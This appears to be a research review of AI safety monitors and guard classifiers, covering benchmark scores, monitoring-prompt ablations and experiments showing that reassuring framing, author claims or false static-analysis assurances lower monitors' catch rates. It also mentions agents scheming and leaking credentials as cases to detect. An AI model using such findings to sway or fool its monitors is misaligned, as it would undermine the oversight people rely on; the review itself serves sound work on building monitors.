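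F1 also rewards a guard for flagging too much. Flagging every run scores 67 on a balanced benchmark and more on one where most runs are unsafe. Jiang and colleagues averaged F1 over six benchmarks, one of which has no safe runs. Five chat guards averaged between 20 and 42, while AgentDoG 4B averaged 80, but flagging every run would also have averaged 80. The agent guards' high scores therefore don't show that they could tell safe runs from unsafe ones, though the low scores do show that the chat guards missed most of the harm.

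ATBench is balanced between safe and unsafe runs, so DynaGuard had to distinguish them to score 89 there. Its developers trained it to apply policies that users write, and Jiang and colleagues gave it the same policies as their own guard. It did about as well as AgentDoG, which specialises in agent runs. This suggests that a written description of the relevant harms can make up for much of a classifier's lack of training on agent logs. However, Pham and colleagues obtained a much lower score from DynaGuard, which is a reason for caution.

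### Separating layout from harm

Feng and colleagues ran one experiment that holds the layout fixed. They trained Qwen3Guard on OpenClaw runs in three stages and tested it on the GPT-5.5 runs after each:

| Training | Catch rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 26% |
| Runs based on a fixed, hand-written list of risks | 61% | 58% |
| Adding risks and attacks found in recent research | 80% | 75% |
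| Adding new runs based on the guard's own errors | 91% | 84% |

The first stage introduced the log format and the new harms together, so its effect could come from either. After that, the format stayed the same while the range of threats grew, and accuracy rose by another 25 points, so familiarity with the format was evidently not enough. Part of the later gain may come from the training runs added in the last stage, and part may again come from the classifier flagging more readily.

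A decisive test would vary layout and harm separately. Researchers could take a harm that chat guards already recognise, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, and put it in a tool log. They could also rewrite a typical agent harm, such as the published password, as an ordinary request and reply containing all the same facts. They would need to ask the guard the same question each time, about the whole text and not only the last message. Missing the bomb-making request in the log would show that the layout was the problem, while missing the password in the chat would show that the type of harm was.

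Pham and colleagues came fairly close to building the material for such a test. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and produced versions of each as a user's prompt, an assistant's reply, a conversation, a single agent's log and a log of several agents working together. They used the resulting 8,500 or so examples to train UniGuard, a very small guard model based on the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.

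Pham and colleagues trained the guard with three goals. The first was to label each example correctly. The second was to form similar internal representations for versions of the same case and dissimilar ones for different cases, which is called contrastive learning. The third was calibration, meaning that the guard's stated confidence should match how often it is right. They penalised overconfidence more than underconfidence because an unsure guard can pass a case to a human.

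UniGuard's F1 rose from 10 to 66 on ATBench. On two benchmarks in which the guard must apply a policy supplied with each case, it rose from 4 to 65 (PolicyGuardBench) and from 57 to 75 (DynaBench). On ordinary chat, its F1 fell by only 0.35 points on average. Without the contrastive goal, which links the versions of a case, the ATBench score was only 43, so linking them improved results beyond what training on many formats achieved alone.

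The ATBench result is less impressive than it looks. If Pham and colleagues used a balanced version, as the other two teams did, flagging every run would have given an F1 of 67. They do not report catch rates or false positive rates, so a large part of the gain could come from the guard flagging more runs of every kind, safe or unsafe. UniGuard's scores probably still carry some information, because when the guard could set aside the quarter or so of ATBench runs it was least confident about, its F1 on the rest rose to 75.

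The study also does not isolate the effect of format. A language model wrote the agent logs using a prompt that required a *new* safety case in the requested format, without content copied from the original. The prompt also assigned each log a typical agent failure, such as trusting a tool's output too much or acting without approval. A case that began as a rude message might become a log in which an agent leaks data. The "same case" in two formats could therefore contain very different facts, and the guard learned new harms along with new formats.

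Leaving out one format at a time had modest effects. Without the single-agent logs, which were nearly half the examples, the ATBench score fell from 66 to 62. Without the multi-agent logs it fell to 63, and dropping any one of the chat formats made almost no difference. Pham and colleagues never removed both kinds of log at once, so each may have compensated for the other's absence.

### Training the monitor instead of changing the task

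Training a guard on agent logs is the main alternative to presenting the logs in a format familiar to it. Training can make the guard much better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones. The Shanghai researchers tested the general model Llama 3.1 8B with the same prompt before and after training it on agent runs. Before training, it flagged 498 of the 500 ATBench runs, including every safe one. After training, it still caught 98% of the unsafe runs but flagged only 23% of the safe ones. Presentation did not contribute to this gain because the prompt stayed the same.

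The training data takes work to produce, though language models can write most of it. The Shanghai laboratory generated over 100,000 runs, and its quality checks rejected about half of what the pipeline produced. Jiang and colleagues used about 20,000 runs, each paired with the safety policy that applied to it. Feng and colleagues had OpenClaw carry out tasks drawn from a pool of 7,308, so their tool outputs are real. The other two teams used language models to invent the tools' responses, and real logs may contain things that a guard trained on invented ones has not seen.

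Training a guard on agent runs can also replace one narrow speciality with another. PolicyGuard 4B, which its developers trained to detect policy violations in agent runs, scored an F1 of 88 on PolicyGuardBench in the tests by Pham and colleagues but only 7 on ATBench. Both benchmarks consist of agent runs, but only PolicyGuardBench supplies the policy that the guard must apply.

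## How far do the wording and structure of the instructions change the verdict?

Rewriting a monitor's instructions is the obvious thing to try first because it takes almost no effort, whereas training a guard model takes thousands of labelled runs. Several experiments have varied the wording, procedure, persona or amount of detail in the instructions while keeping the judged material fixed, but none ranked its prompts by how familiar they would be to the model.

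### Twelve prompts with one definition of harm

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested 12 judge prompts on HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests. Six models each answered every request once. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled each answer harmful or not harmful under every prompt, which produced about 28,800 verdicts. All 12 prompts defined harm the same way, as specific, actionable information that enables the requested harmful behaviour.

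The 12 prompts follow a 2 × 2 × 3 design. In half of them, the judge breaks the answer into individual claims and calls the answer harmful if any claim is dangerous, while in the other half it judges the answer as a whole. Half of each group give the judge a persona, such as a senior safety evaluator with long experience of content moderation, and the rest only state the task. Zhang worded each of the four combinations in three ways.

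Depending on the prompt, the judge classified between 13.3% and 37.5% of the same DeepSeek V3 answers as harmful. Rewording the prompt while keeping the procedure and persona fixed changed the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points. The rate for GPT-4.1's answers was between 3% and 5% under every prompt.

Averaging Zhang's published rates over the six models shows the pattern:

| Procedure and persona | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
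|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, expert persona | 6.6% | 5.7% | 15.8% |
| Claim by claim, no persona | 10.2% | 8.9% | 17.2% |
| Overall judgement, expert persona | 12.9% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Overall judgement, no persona | 14.5% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

Wording changed the average rate more than procedure or persona did. Wording 3 averaged 17.0%, while the other two averaged 11.0% and 8.4%. Wording 3 also gave the highest rate, or tied for it, in 23 of the 24 combinations of model, procedure and persona. Prompts that asked for an overall judgement averaged 13.6%, compared with 10.7% for those that went claim by claim. Prompts without a persona averaged 12.9%, compared with 11.4% for those with one.

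It is unclear why wording 3 was so strict. Zhang points to the personas, a "seasoned content safety specialist" in wording 3 and a "senior AI safety evaluator" in wording 1. But the gap also appears without a persona. One of the claim-by-claim prompts begins "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", and its stricter counterpart begins "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". That difference alone seems unlikely to have raised the average from 10.2% to 17.2%. The paper's appendix prints these opening instructions in full but only outlines the message that presents each case, so some of the cause may lie in that message.

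Most of the variation came from copyright requests, whose harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts. The rate varied by 5.4 points for misinformation and 3.5 for cybercrime. It did not vary for harassment, because the judge found no harmful answers under any prompt. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench. The published figures imply that the average rate over the six models varied by no more than about 3.5 points on the other 300 requests.

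Zhang suggests that copyright answers are ambiguous, for example when a model paraphrases a protected text. The definition may also fit copyright cases poorly. A model that recites a page of a novel does harm by reciting it, but it hasn't given anyone "actionable information". A small change of wording could therefore change whether the judge decides that the definition covers such a case.

Nobody labelled the answers by hand, so the study shows that the prompts produce different verdicts but not which verdicts are right. Wording 3 may catch harm that the others miss, or it may raise more false alarms. The verdicts shifted in the same direction for nearly every model, which suggests that the wording changed the threshold for flagging. Only labelled cases could show whether it also changed how well the models distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

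The persona result provides little evidence about familiar task framings, because every prompt gave the judge the same task of evaluating answers for harm, and the persona only added credentials.

### Separating wording from noise

Zhang ran each prompt only once, and a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Random noise is very unlikely to explain why one wording was stricter in 23 of 24 comparisons, but it could explain some of the smaller differences.

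Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this noise and subtracted it. (Their co-author is a different Zhang.) They gave 880 items to 25 judge models. Depending on the item, the judge had to say whether a statement was true, rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choose the more relevant of two passages or choose the better of two responses. Each item came with two instructions that asked for the same thing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The judges also answered the same instruction twice. The measure is a subtraction:

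cost of rewording = disagreement between two wordings − disagreement between two runs of one wording

For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the summaries for coherence, it gave the same rating under both wordings for 79.2% of them. It gave the same rating for 99.8% when asked again with the same wording, so rewording lowered agreement by 20.6 percentage points.

Across judges, the average loss was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Models from the same developer tend to behave similarly. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show a loss of more than two points, the smallest they considered meaningful, only for coherence and factual accuracy.

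Much of the coherence result comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the drop shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4, because most of the original disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. Many monitors score cases from 1 to 10, and a small change in score matters only if it crosses the alert threshold. If alerts begin at 8, a rewording that turns a 4 into a 5 has no effect, but if it turns an 8 into a 7, the case is no longer flagged.

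Storf and colleagues found that a scale from 1 to 10 worked significantly better than a yes-or-no answer at low false positive rates. A yes-or-no answer can also hide a drop in the judge's confidence, because a less confident "yes" is still recorded as "yes".

*JudgeSense* has no safety task, and its instructions are one or two lines long. For its two-way choices, the share of verdicts that changed is close to the 3.5 points by which Zhang's rates could have moved outside copyright. But Bellibatlu and colleagues counted every changed verdict, whereas in Zhang's rates a change from harmless to harmful cancels out a change from harmful to harmless.

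The effect of rewording also depends on how the model is run. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the coherence task to Claude Haiku through an agent program, in batches of 50, its agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The measured drop from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, but only because the judge had become so inconsistent that there was less agreement for rewording to reduce.

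### Rewording a safety policy for agent transcripts

The test closest to monitoring is in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). Language models read an agent's transcript with a written safety policy and labelled the transcript safe or unsafe. A language model rewrote the policy by changing the sentence structure, substituting synonyms, or moving the exceptions from the body to a separate section at the front. Three human annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions and threshold. Weng and colleagues then counted how many more verdicts changed after a rewrite than when they reran the same prompt.

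| Judge | Verdicts changed by equivalent rewrites, beyond noise | Verdicts changed by a more lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | none | 59.0% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the policy itself changed from strict to lenient. Nearly all the verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe, as they should have.

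In Weng and colleagues' figures, the real change had several times the effect of the cosmetic ones for every judge, and the largest model showed no effect from rewording beyond its ordinary noise. These figures don't support their conclusion that the judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". Cosmetic changes are still a practical problem for small judges. Moving the exceptions was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the four small judges, and for DeepSeek it changed 9.1% of verdicts beyond noise.

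Small judges also reacted to details unrelated to safety. Adding version numbers and review committee notes to the policy changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of this is noise, since GPT-5.4-mini, whose verdicts changed most, gave a different verdict on 6.8% of identical reruns. Weng and colleagues suggest that the official details made the policy seem stricter. If so, making a prompt look like a real compliance document could lead a monitor to flag more runs without helping it tell good runs from bad ones.

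Rewording also changed the verdict on different cases for different judges. For any two judges, the affected cases overlapped by less than 20%. A designer therefore can't assume that the best wording for one model will suit another. Sclar and colleagues found much the same for prompt layouts.

A consistent verdict can also be wrong. In one of Weng and colleagues' examples, an agent correctly refused an illegal request. The judge called the run unsafe every time under the original policy, but safe after the policy's exceptions were moved. They rightly count this as a failure of consistency, but moving the exceptions also seems to have corrected a mistake. Similarly, in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying a scoring rubric increased agreement among judge models but did not bring them closer to human ratings.

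### Removing parts of a monitoring prompt

The studies above changed the phrasing of the instructions, while *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an experiment that changed how much the instructions contained. Apollo started with a prompt of about 281 lines in 15 sections. It names and defines a type of failure, sets out a step-by-step analysis, lists what counts and what doesn't, explains every score from 1 to 10 and ends with a complete worked example.

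Apollo removed parts of this prompt and had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score 1,094 transcripts of coding agents. The transcripts covered five types of failure: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unauthorised deletions and broader security problems. Each version of the prompt received two marks, averaged over the three models.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the monitor's score and a reference score:

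error = average of |monitor's score − reference score|

Rank correlation (Spearman's) measures how well the monitor orders the transcripts from least to most severe. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. If three transcripts have reference scores of 2, 5 and 8, a monitor that scores them 4, 7 and 10 has an average error of 2 but a rank correlation of 1, because every score is too high by the same amount. A monitor that scores them 2, 8 and 5 also has an average error of 2, but its rank correlation is only 0.5. Adjusting the alert threshold would correct for the uniformly high scores but not for the wrong order.

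With the full prompt, the average error was 0.975 points and the rank correlation was 0.827. Apollo estimates that changes of less than about 0.04 in the error, or 0.05 in the correlation, could be noise.

| Part removed | Change in error | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Written-out reasoning | +0.254 | −0.073 |
| Rubric explaining each score | +0.084 | +0.003 |
| Worked example | +0.045 | +0.007 |
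| Instruction to judge only the agent's actions | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Lists of aggravating and mitigating factors | +0.001 | −0.004 |
| Definition of the failure | −0.008 | +0.002 |
| Questions about context, with the factor lists | −0.017 | +0.002 |
| Lists of what counts as a failure | −0.028 | +0.005 |

Only the written-out reasoning clearly affected how the models ranked the transcripts. Removing the rubric or the worked example left the ranking as good as before but moved the scores further from the reference. Removing the definition made no measurable difference. For individual failure types, the change in error ranged from −0.089 to +0.068, about what noise would produce in samples a fifth of the size.

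Apollo removed the definition, the context questions, the factor lists and the lists of what counts together. This cut the prompt to two thirds of its length and raised the error by only 0.013. Also removing the instruction about the agent's actions brought the total increase to 0.059.

Shortening sections worked better than deleting them. Condensing the prompt to 45% of its original length raised the error by 0.044, while prompts cut to a similar length mostly by deleting whole sections raised it by 0.16 to 0.19. Condensing to 12% of the original length raised the error by 0.173 and lowered the rank correlation by 0.053. Designers can therefore probably cut a good deal from a long prompt, but shortening the rubric and the example is a better first step than removing them.

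### Where the reference scores came from

The reference scores depend partly on the prompt. For Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), staff used a language model to insert failures into real coding sessions. A pipeline of several models, which had access to what had been inserted, then scored, reviewed and corrected each case. The staff adjusted the pipeline until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand.

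A monitor does well on this test by agreeing with that pipeline. As Apollo acknowledges, the pipeline used the same rubric, so removing the rubric from the prompt was almost certain to raise the error. This objection applies less to the effect on rank correlation, although a bias shared among language models could still distort it.

Apollo also has a commercial interest in the subject. It is building Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents, which it describes in *From Research to Product* on its website. This is a reason to want independent replication, although finding that most of a company's long prompt is unnecessary does not obviously help that company sell its products.

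Even with the full prompt and its rubric, models could disagree widely. In one case from the calibration study, an agent committed a website token that is public by design. The reference score was 2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 1, Claude Sonnet 5 gave 3, GPT-5.5 gave 7 and GPT-5.4 Nano gave 8. An alert threshold that suits one model may therefore be quite wrong for another.

### Written reasoning and native reasoning

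The largest effect in Apollo's table came from removing the written-out reasoning, and it probably has little to do with presentation. Many recent models can reason privately before they answer, which Apollo calls native reasoning. Apollo switched this off for the main experiment, so removing the written-out reasoning meant the models scored each transcript without working through it at all.

In a further test, Apollo removed the whole step-by-step procedure, kept a worked example without any reasoning and varied the amount of native reasoning:

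| Native reasoning | Extra error compared with the full prompt |
|---|---|
| Off | +0.330 |
| Medium | +0.109 |
| High | +0.062 |

Native reasoning at its highest setting recovered about four fifths of the loss. It did not improve results with the full prompt, whose error stayed between 0.975 and 0.994. Either kind of reasoning seems to be enough, with a small advantage for the structured kind.

The effect of native reasoning also varies with model size. In Apollo's calibration study, where the required answer already included a detailed written rationale, native reasoning improved the rank correlation of small monitors by 0.06 to 0.09 but made almost no difference for most of the strongest ones. Designers comparing familiar and unfamiliar presentations should give the model the same opportunity to reason in both, since a difference in reasoning could easily have a larger effect than the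 presentation itself.

### Changing the level and changing the order

Zhang and Apollo Research seem to reach opposite conclusions. Zhang rephrased prompts without changing the definition of harm, and the harmful rate for one model nearly tripled. Apollo deleted whole sections, including the definition, and the results hardly changed.

The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. Zhang's judge had to label each answer yes or no, so a slight change in strictness could flip every case near the boundary. HarmBench has many such cases involving copyright. Apollo's monitors gave graded scores, and its transcripts covered the full range of severity. Apollo also averaged over three models, which would hide the effect of a prompt that made one model stricter and another more lenient.

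The two sets of results are compatible if instructions mostly affect how severely a model judges cases and have less effect on how it ranks them. Apollo's rubric and example had this effect. Zhang's results also fit, because the order of the six models from safest to least safe was fairly stable under all 12 prompts, with the main reversals among the models in the middle. Most changes of wording would then affect how readily a model flags cases, but not how well it distinguishes worse cases from milder ones.

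In one clear exception, Storf and colleagues found that choosing a better prompt made a monitor better at distinguishing scheming from other behaviour. An agent is scheming when it covertly pursues a goal its users did not give it. They compared 15 prompts and labelled the test cases by running checks in the agent's environment, so their results don't depend on another model's opinion. Their version of AUROC covers only low false positive rates, and on it guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. With Kimi K2.6 as the monitor, the prompt that did best on training data scored 0.19 higher on the test data than an untuned minimal prompt.

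Storf and colleagues also tried revising the prompt by hand after studying its errors, optimising it automatically and, for Kimi, training the model itself. None of these methods significantly improved on the best of the 15 prompts for Kimi, and with other models the extra work sometimes made the monitor worse on realistic cases. Storf and colleagues recommend writing a varied set of prompts, testing them all and keeping the best. This is sensible, and a familiar framing could be one of the prompts tested.

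### What the models may already know

Familiarity could explain why some parts of a prompt matter more than others. Models' training data probably includes a great deal about leaked credentials and deleted databases, so defining these failures in the prompt may add nothing. But a model can't learn from general text what a 7 means on Apollo's scale, so the prompt has to explain it. This is an interpretation of the results, since Apollo did not set out to test familiarity.

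Any capable model should recognise that the coding agent caused a serious leak when it copied the password into a public web folder. Apollo's rubric gives a 9 to credentials exposed on internet-facing systems. A monitor without the rubric might reasonably answer 7, and if the company reviews only scores of 8 or more, nobody will look at the case.

Apollo's harshest cut to the instructions fits this interpretation best. It removed the definition, the lists, the rubric and the worked example, leaving little beyond the reasoning procedure. The error rose by 0.471, the largest increase in the study, but the rank correlation fell by only 0.021, which is within the noise. The models still ranked the transcripts about as well as before but gave them less accurate scores.

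A simpler explanation for why the definition didn't matter is that the prompt repeats itself. Apollo removed the definition, but the lists of what counts, the rubric and the worked example still described the failure. Even the largest cut left the opening lines, which name the failure, and the instructions on what to record about each instance. For exposed credentials, these include recording where the credential ended up, which is most of what a reader needs to judge severity.

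The gain Storf and colleagues found gives some further support to the familiarity reading. Scheming is much vaguer than a leaked password, and a model has probably seen few transcripts labelled as scheming, so a monitor might need more help to recognise it. But their 15 prompts differed in many ways, and the researchers did not establish which difference produced the gain.

The interpretation would be easier to test with a failure that no model could know from its training, such as breaking a company rule that agents may not edit files in a certain folder during the last week of a quarter. Removing every passage that defines or explains the rule should ruin the monitor's ranking. If familiarity made the definition of leaked credentials dispensable, removing the equivalent passages about them should not have that effect. Designers also need to watch for models with a firm idea of a familiar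 term, which they may apply even when the prompt defines the term differently.

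## What happens when the monitor is asked to review code?

"Code review" is one of these familiar terms, and it is the most natural task to borrow when the monitored system is a coding agent. Such agents usually deliver their work as changes to a program, so it is already in the right format. Models have probably also seen a great many reviews. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that by August 2026, developers on the code-hosting site GitHub were merging nearly 130 million pull requests a month, which are proposed changes that someone reviews before they become part of the program.

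OpenAI already treats code review as a form of monitoring. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer OpenAI trained for its Codex coding agent and calls automated code review "a practical output monitor". By October 2025 the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, along with every pull request inside OpenAI.

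A review request normally includes a title, a description of the change's purpose, the author's name and often the results of earlier automated scans, as well as the code. In the password case, the author might write in the description that the status page could not load its settings, that this change fixes the problem, and that all the checks passed. All of that could be true and the password would still be public. The party under review writes much of this context and can misuse it.

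Ordinary code review is seldom about security. *SeRe* (2026) cites a finding that only 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome browser, addressed security. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites a figure below 1% for 430,000 comments from open-source projects. Reviewers mostly ask whether a change works and will be easy to maintain. A monitor that imitated the typical reviewer would therefore focus mostly on questions that have little to do with harm.

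It might also adopt the wrong threshold. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They wanted the reviewer to report the findings with the highest expected value:

value of a report = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a report takes an hour, a false alarm wastes another two, and missing an ordinary bug would lose ten hours of work. A report is worth making if it is more than 25% likely to be correct. If the flaw is a hidden backdoor that would lose 1,000 hours of work, the threshold falls to about 0.3%. The numbers are invented, but this example illustrates why a sensible threshold for reviewing bugs can be far too high for catching sabotage.

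### The same code with different text around it

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, measured how much the text around code affects a model's verdict on it. They gave eight models 435 C and C++ functions with known security flaws, and the repaired version of each. They also used 1,242 Java and 970 Python snippets. All of these were flawed, so they can show changes in the catch rate but not in the false positive rate.

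In every request, the researchers told the model that it was a security reviewer and asked for a yes-or-no verdict, a line number and an explanation of at most ten words. The neutral version only asked the model to review the code and classify it as safe or vulnerable. The other versions added or changed a sentence about the code's author, the task or an earlier check. Each manipulation had a reassuring and an alarming form, and the researchers worded each form in two ways.

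The table gives the effect of switching from the reassuring form to the alarming one, averaged over the eight models' published results for C and C++.

| Reassuring form | Alarming form | Catch rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A principal security engineer wrote the code | A newly hired junior developer wrote it | +11 points | +11 points |
| A long-time contributor wrote it | A first-time contributor wrote it | +15 | +14 |
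| Recognising safe code prevents delays | Missing a flaw can lead to a breach | +25 | +26 |
| Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of those guidelines | +20 | +18 |
| An automated analysis marked it safe | An automated analysis marked it vulnerable | +15 | +14 |
| It passed the security checks | It did not pass them | +12 | +13 |

Shahriar and colleagues summarise each model's susceptibility by dividing the gap in its catch rate by its catch rate under the neutral prompt:

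susceptibility = |catch rate (alarming) − catch rate (reassuring)| / catch rate (neutral)

Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, caught 92.4% of the flawed C and C++ functions when asked to look for violations, 75.5% when asked to verify compliance and 73.1% under the neutral prompt. Its susceptibility to framing was 23%, which is the 16.9-point gap between the first two rates divided by the neutral rate. Averaged over models, wordings and languages, susceptibility was 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for prior verdicts and 18.4% for the author.

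These percentages are relative, so a given gap looks larger for models that flag little to begin with. DeepSeek V3.1's gap for the same change was 22 points, not much wider than Claude's, but its susceptibility was 67% because it caught only a third of the flaws under the neutral prompt.

### Verifying compliance or looking for violations

Framing was the only manipulation that moved every model in the expected direction in all three languages. Shahriar and colleagues illustrate framing by contrasting "verify this code meets security standards", which suggests a routine compliance check, with "identify security threats", which suggests a search for ways to attack the program. The wordings they tested were more alike, since both referred to secure coding guidelines, but they acknowledge that checking for compliance and looking for violations are still different tasks.

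Asking for violations raised the average catch rate by 16 points compared with the neutral prompt, while asking for compliance lowered it by 3.5. Adding a warning about the consequences of breaches made almost no difference, but adding a reminder that false alarms cause delays lowered the catch rate by 25 points. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the role of security reviewer already implies that missed flaws are harmful, so only the reminder about delays adds a new reason to answer "safe".

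This result is a problem for the proposal to present monitoring as code review, because real code reviewers are often told to limit what they report. The guidelines that Trębacz and colleagues tested ranged from reporting as many findings as possible to reporting only the most critical and certain ones. A designer who copies familiar review instructions may unintentionally tell the monitor to be lenient.

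### Authors and earlier verdicts

The author's reputation affected the five open models much more than the three commercial ones. Attributing the code to a junior developer instead of a senior security engineer raised the open models' catch rate by 18 points on average. GPT-5.2, by contrast, caught slightly more flaws when the code was attributed to the senior engineer.

Claude's overall catch rate was almost the same for junior and senior authors. It caught 12 flaws only when the author was junior and 15 only when the author was senior, which Shahriar and colleagues interpret as two opposing effects that cancel out. These 27 functions are only 6% of the total, so ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the difference in verdicts. The researchers repeated the experiment on a smaller sample, where Claude's overall gap was not significant, but they don't say how many individual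 verdicts changed when they reran an identical prompt.

Earlier verdicts had larger effects on Claude. It caught about 61% of the flaws when an automated analysis had supposedly marked the code safe, and 89% when the analysis had marked it vulnerable. GPT-5.2 again reacted the other way, and the "vulnerable" label lowered its catch rate by nine percentage points.

Relying on an earlier verdict may not be a bias, because a scan result is evidence, and a reviewer who cannot settle the question from the code has good reason to use it. Shahriar and colleagues reply that a closer look at harmless code would find nothing, so it should not raise the false positive rate. But they assigned the labels regardless of whether the code was flawed, so even a reviewer who trusted scans a sensible amount would have made more mistakes. The framing results don't have this problem, because a sentence about delays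 is not evidence about the code.

### More flags, but no better at finding flaws

The catch rate and the false positive rate moved together. Across all 48 combinations of model, manipulation and wording, a one-point change in the catch rate came with a 0.99-point change in the false positive rate. The share of flags that were correct mostly stayed between 49% and 55%. Shahriar and colleagues compare the surrounding text to a volume knob, since it changed how willing the models were to flag code but not how well they could tell which code to flag.

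The task framing results for individual models show how closely the two rates moved, and also how badly the models did throughout:

| Model | Catch rate, verifying compliance → looking for violations | False positive rate, same change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83% → 94% | 79% → 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% → 92% | 68% → 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% → 97% | 87% → 94% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45% → 76% | 44% → 75% |
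| LLaMA 3.3 | 38% → 68% | 38% → 64% |

In this table d', the measure of discrimination, is never above 0.3, so the models could barely tell a flawed function from its repaired version under any instructions. When a model has almost no discrimination, anything that makes it flag more has to raise its flagging rates for flawed and repaired functions equally, so some of the matching increase is unavoidable. None of these cues helped the models notice flaws they had been missing, but the experiment didn't test whether the same cues would harm a monitor that was already good at the task.

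Gemini's results are slight evidence that they might. It was best at telling flawed code from sound code under the neutral prompt, catching 92% of the flaws with a false positive rate of about 80%. Asking it to find violations raised its catch rate by five percentage points and its false positive rate by 14.

Many of the extra flags were also right by accident. GPT-5.2 called nine flawed functions vulnerable only when the supposed author was a senior security engineer. It identified the actual flaw in two, was partly right about two more and clearly wrong about five. In one case the program would crash on duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 reported a nonexistent memory error. Nine functions are a small sample, and the ten-word limit left little room for a careful explanation.

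Chen, Wang and colleagues found the same problem in a commercial reviewer, CodeRabbit, which they compared with their own system, PRGuard, on 12 real vulnerabilities. Each system blocked 10 of the 12 pull requests, but PRGuard identified and substantiated the right flaw in all 10 it blocked, while CodeRabbit did so in only four. The comparison favours PRGuard because it had originally discovered these vulnerabilities. On 14 other changes that were each missing a necessary check, each system blocked nine, but PRGuard identified three times as many of the flaws as CodeRabbit.

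If a monitor correctly flags code but gives the wrong explanation, the result may be almost as bad as a miss. An investigator who checks the reported problem, finds nothing and closes the case will leave the real problem in place. Having another model check the explanations is not a reliable remedy. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) reports that judge models missed 87% of the reasoning errors found by a more structured audit.

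### Flaws that take reasoning to find

Shahriar and colleagues divided the 14 most common types of flaw into two groups. Some have a recognisable pattern, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Others require the reviewer to follow values or the state of the program through a function, such as using memory after the program has released it. Detection of the second group was more sensitive to the surrounding text, by a factor of about 2 for information about the author, 1.6 for prior verdicts and 1.3 for task framing. The reminder about delays was an exception, because it suppressed detection of both groups almost equally.

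This is probably because models are less sure about flaws that need reasoning, so a small nudge is enough to change the verdict. That explanation fits the earlier prediction that presentation should matter most on cases a monitor gets right only some of the time. However, the grouping is debatable. The researchers put race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the timing of events, among the recognisable patterns, but Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, lists a race condition among the flaws that models most consistently miss, because finding it requires reasoning about time.

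Agent misconduct probably resembles the reasoning group more often. In the password case, no single line of the log looks wrong.

### Notes from a static-analysis tool

Companies often give a model the findings of static-analysis tools, which examine code without running it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested specific claims that a model could check, such as a note that a certain line ensures a number is not negative, whereas the prior verdicts that Shahriar and colleagues used were bare labels it could not check.

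The researchers built an analyser that lists the risky operations in a function, with notes on which safety checks are in place for each and what remains unprotected. They then altered some of the notes so that they wrongly described a missing check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). They always compared these with true notes about the same operations, so the amount and placement of the text stayed about the same. They used 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions and ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations.

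DeepSeek's non-reasoning model caught 75% of 83 flawed functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances. False alarms were intended to make the model flag more of the 67 repaired functions, but it correctly cleared 79% of them with false alarms, compared with 67% with true notes.

Liu and Gao measured the asymmetry by how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

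asymmetry = shift towards "safe" after false assurances − shift towards "vulnerable" after false alarms

If the notes changed only the models' willingness to flag, the two shifts should be about equal and the asymmetry zero. Liu and Gao wrote down their prediction before testing seven new models. False assurances moved those models 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points *away* from "vulnerable". The asymmetry was 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). For four of the seven models, false assurances significantly lowered the catch rate, by 13 to 19 points.

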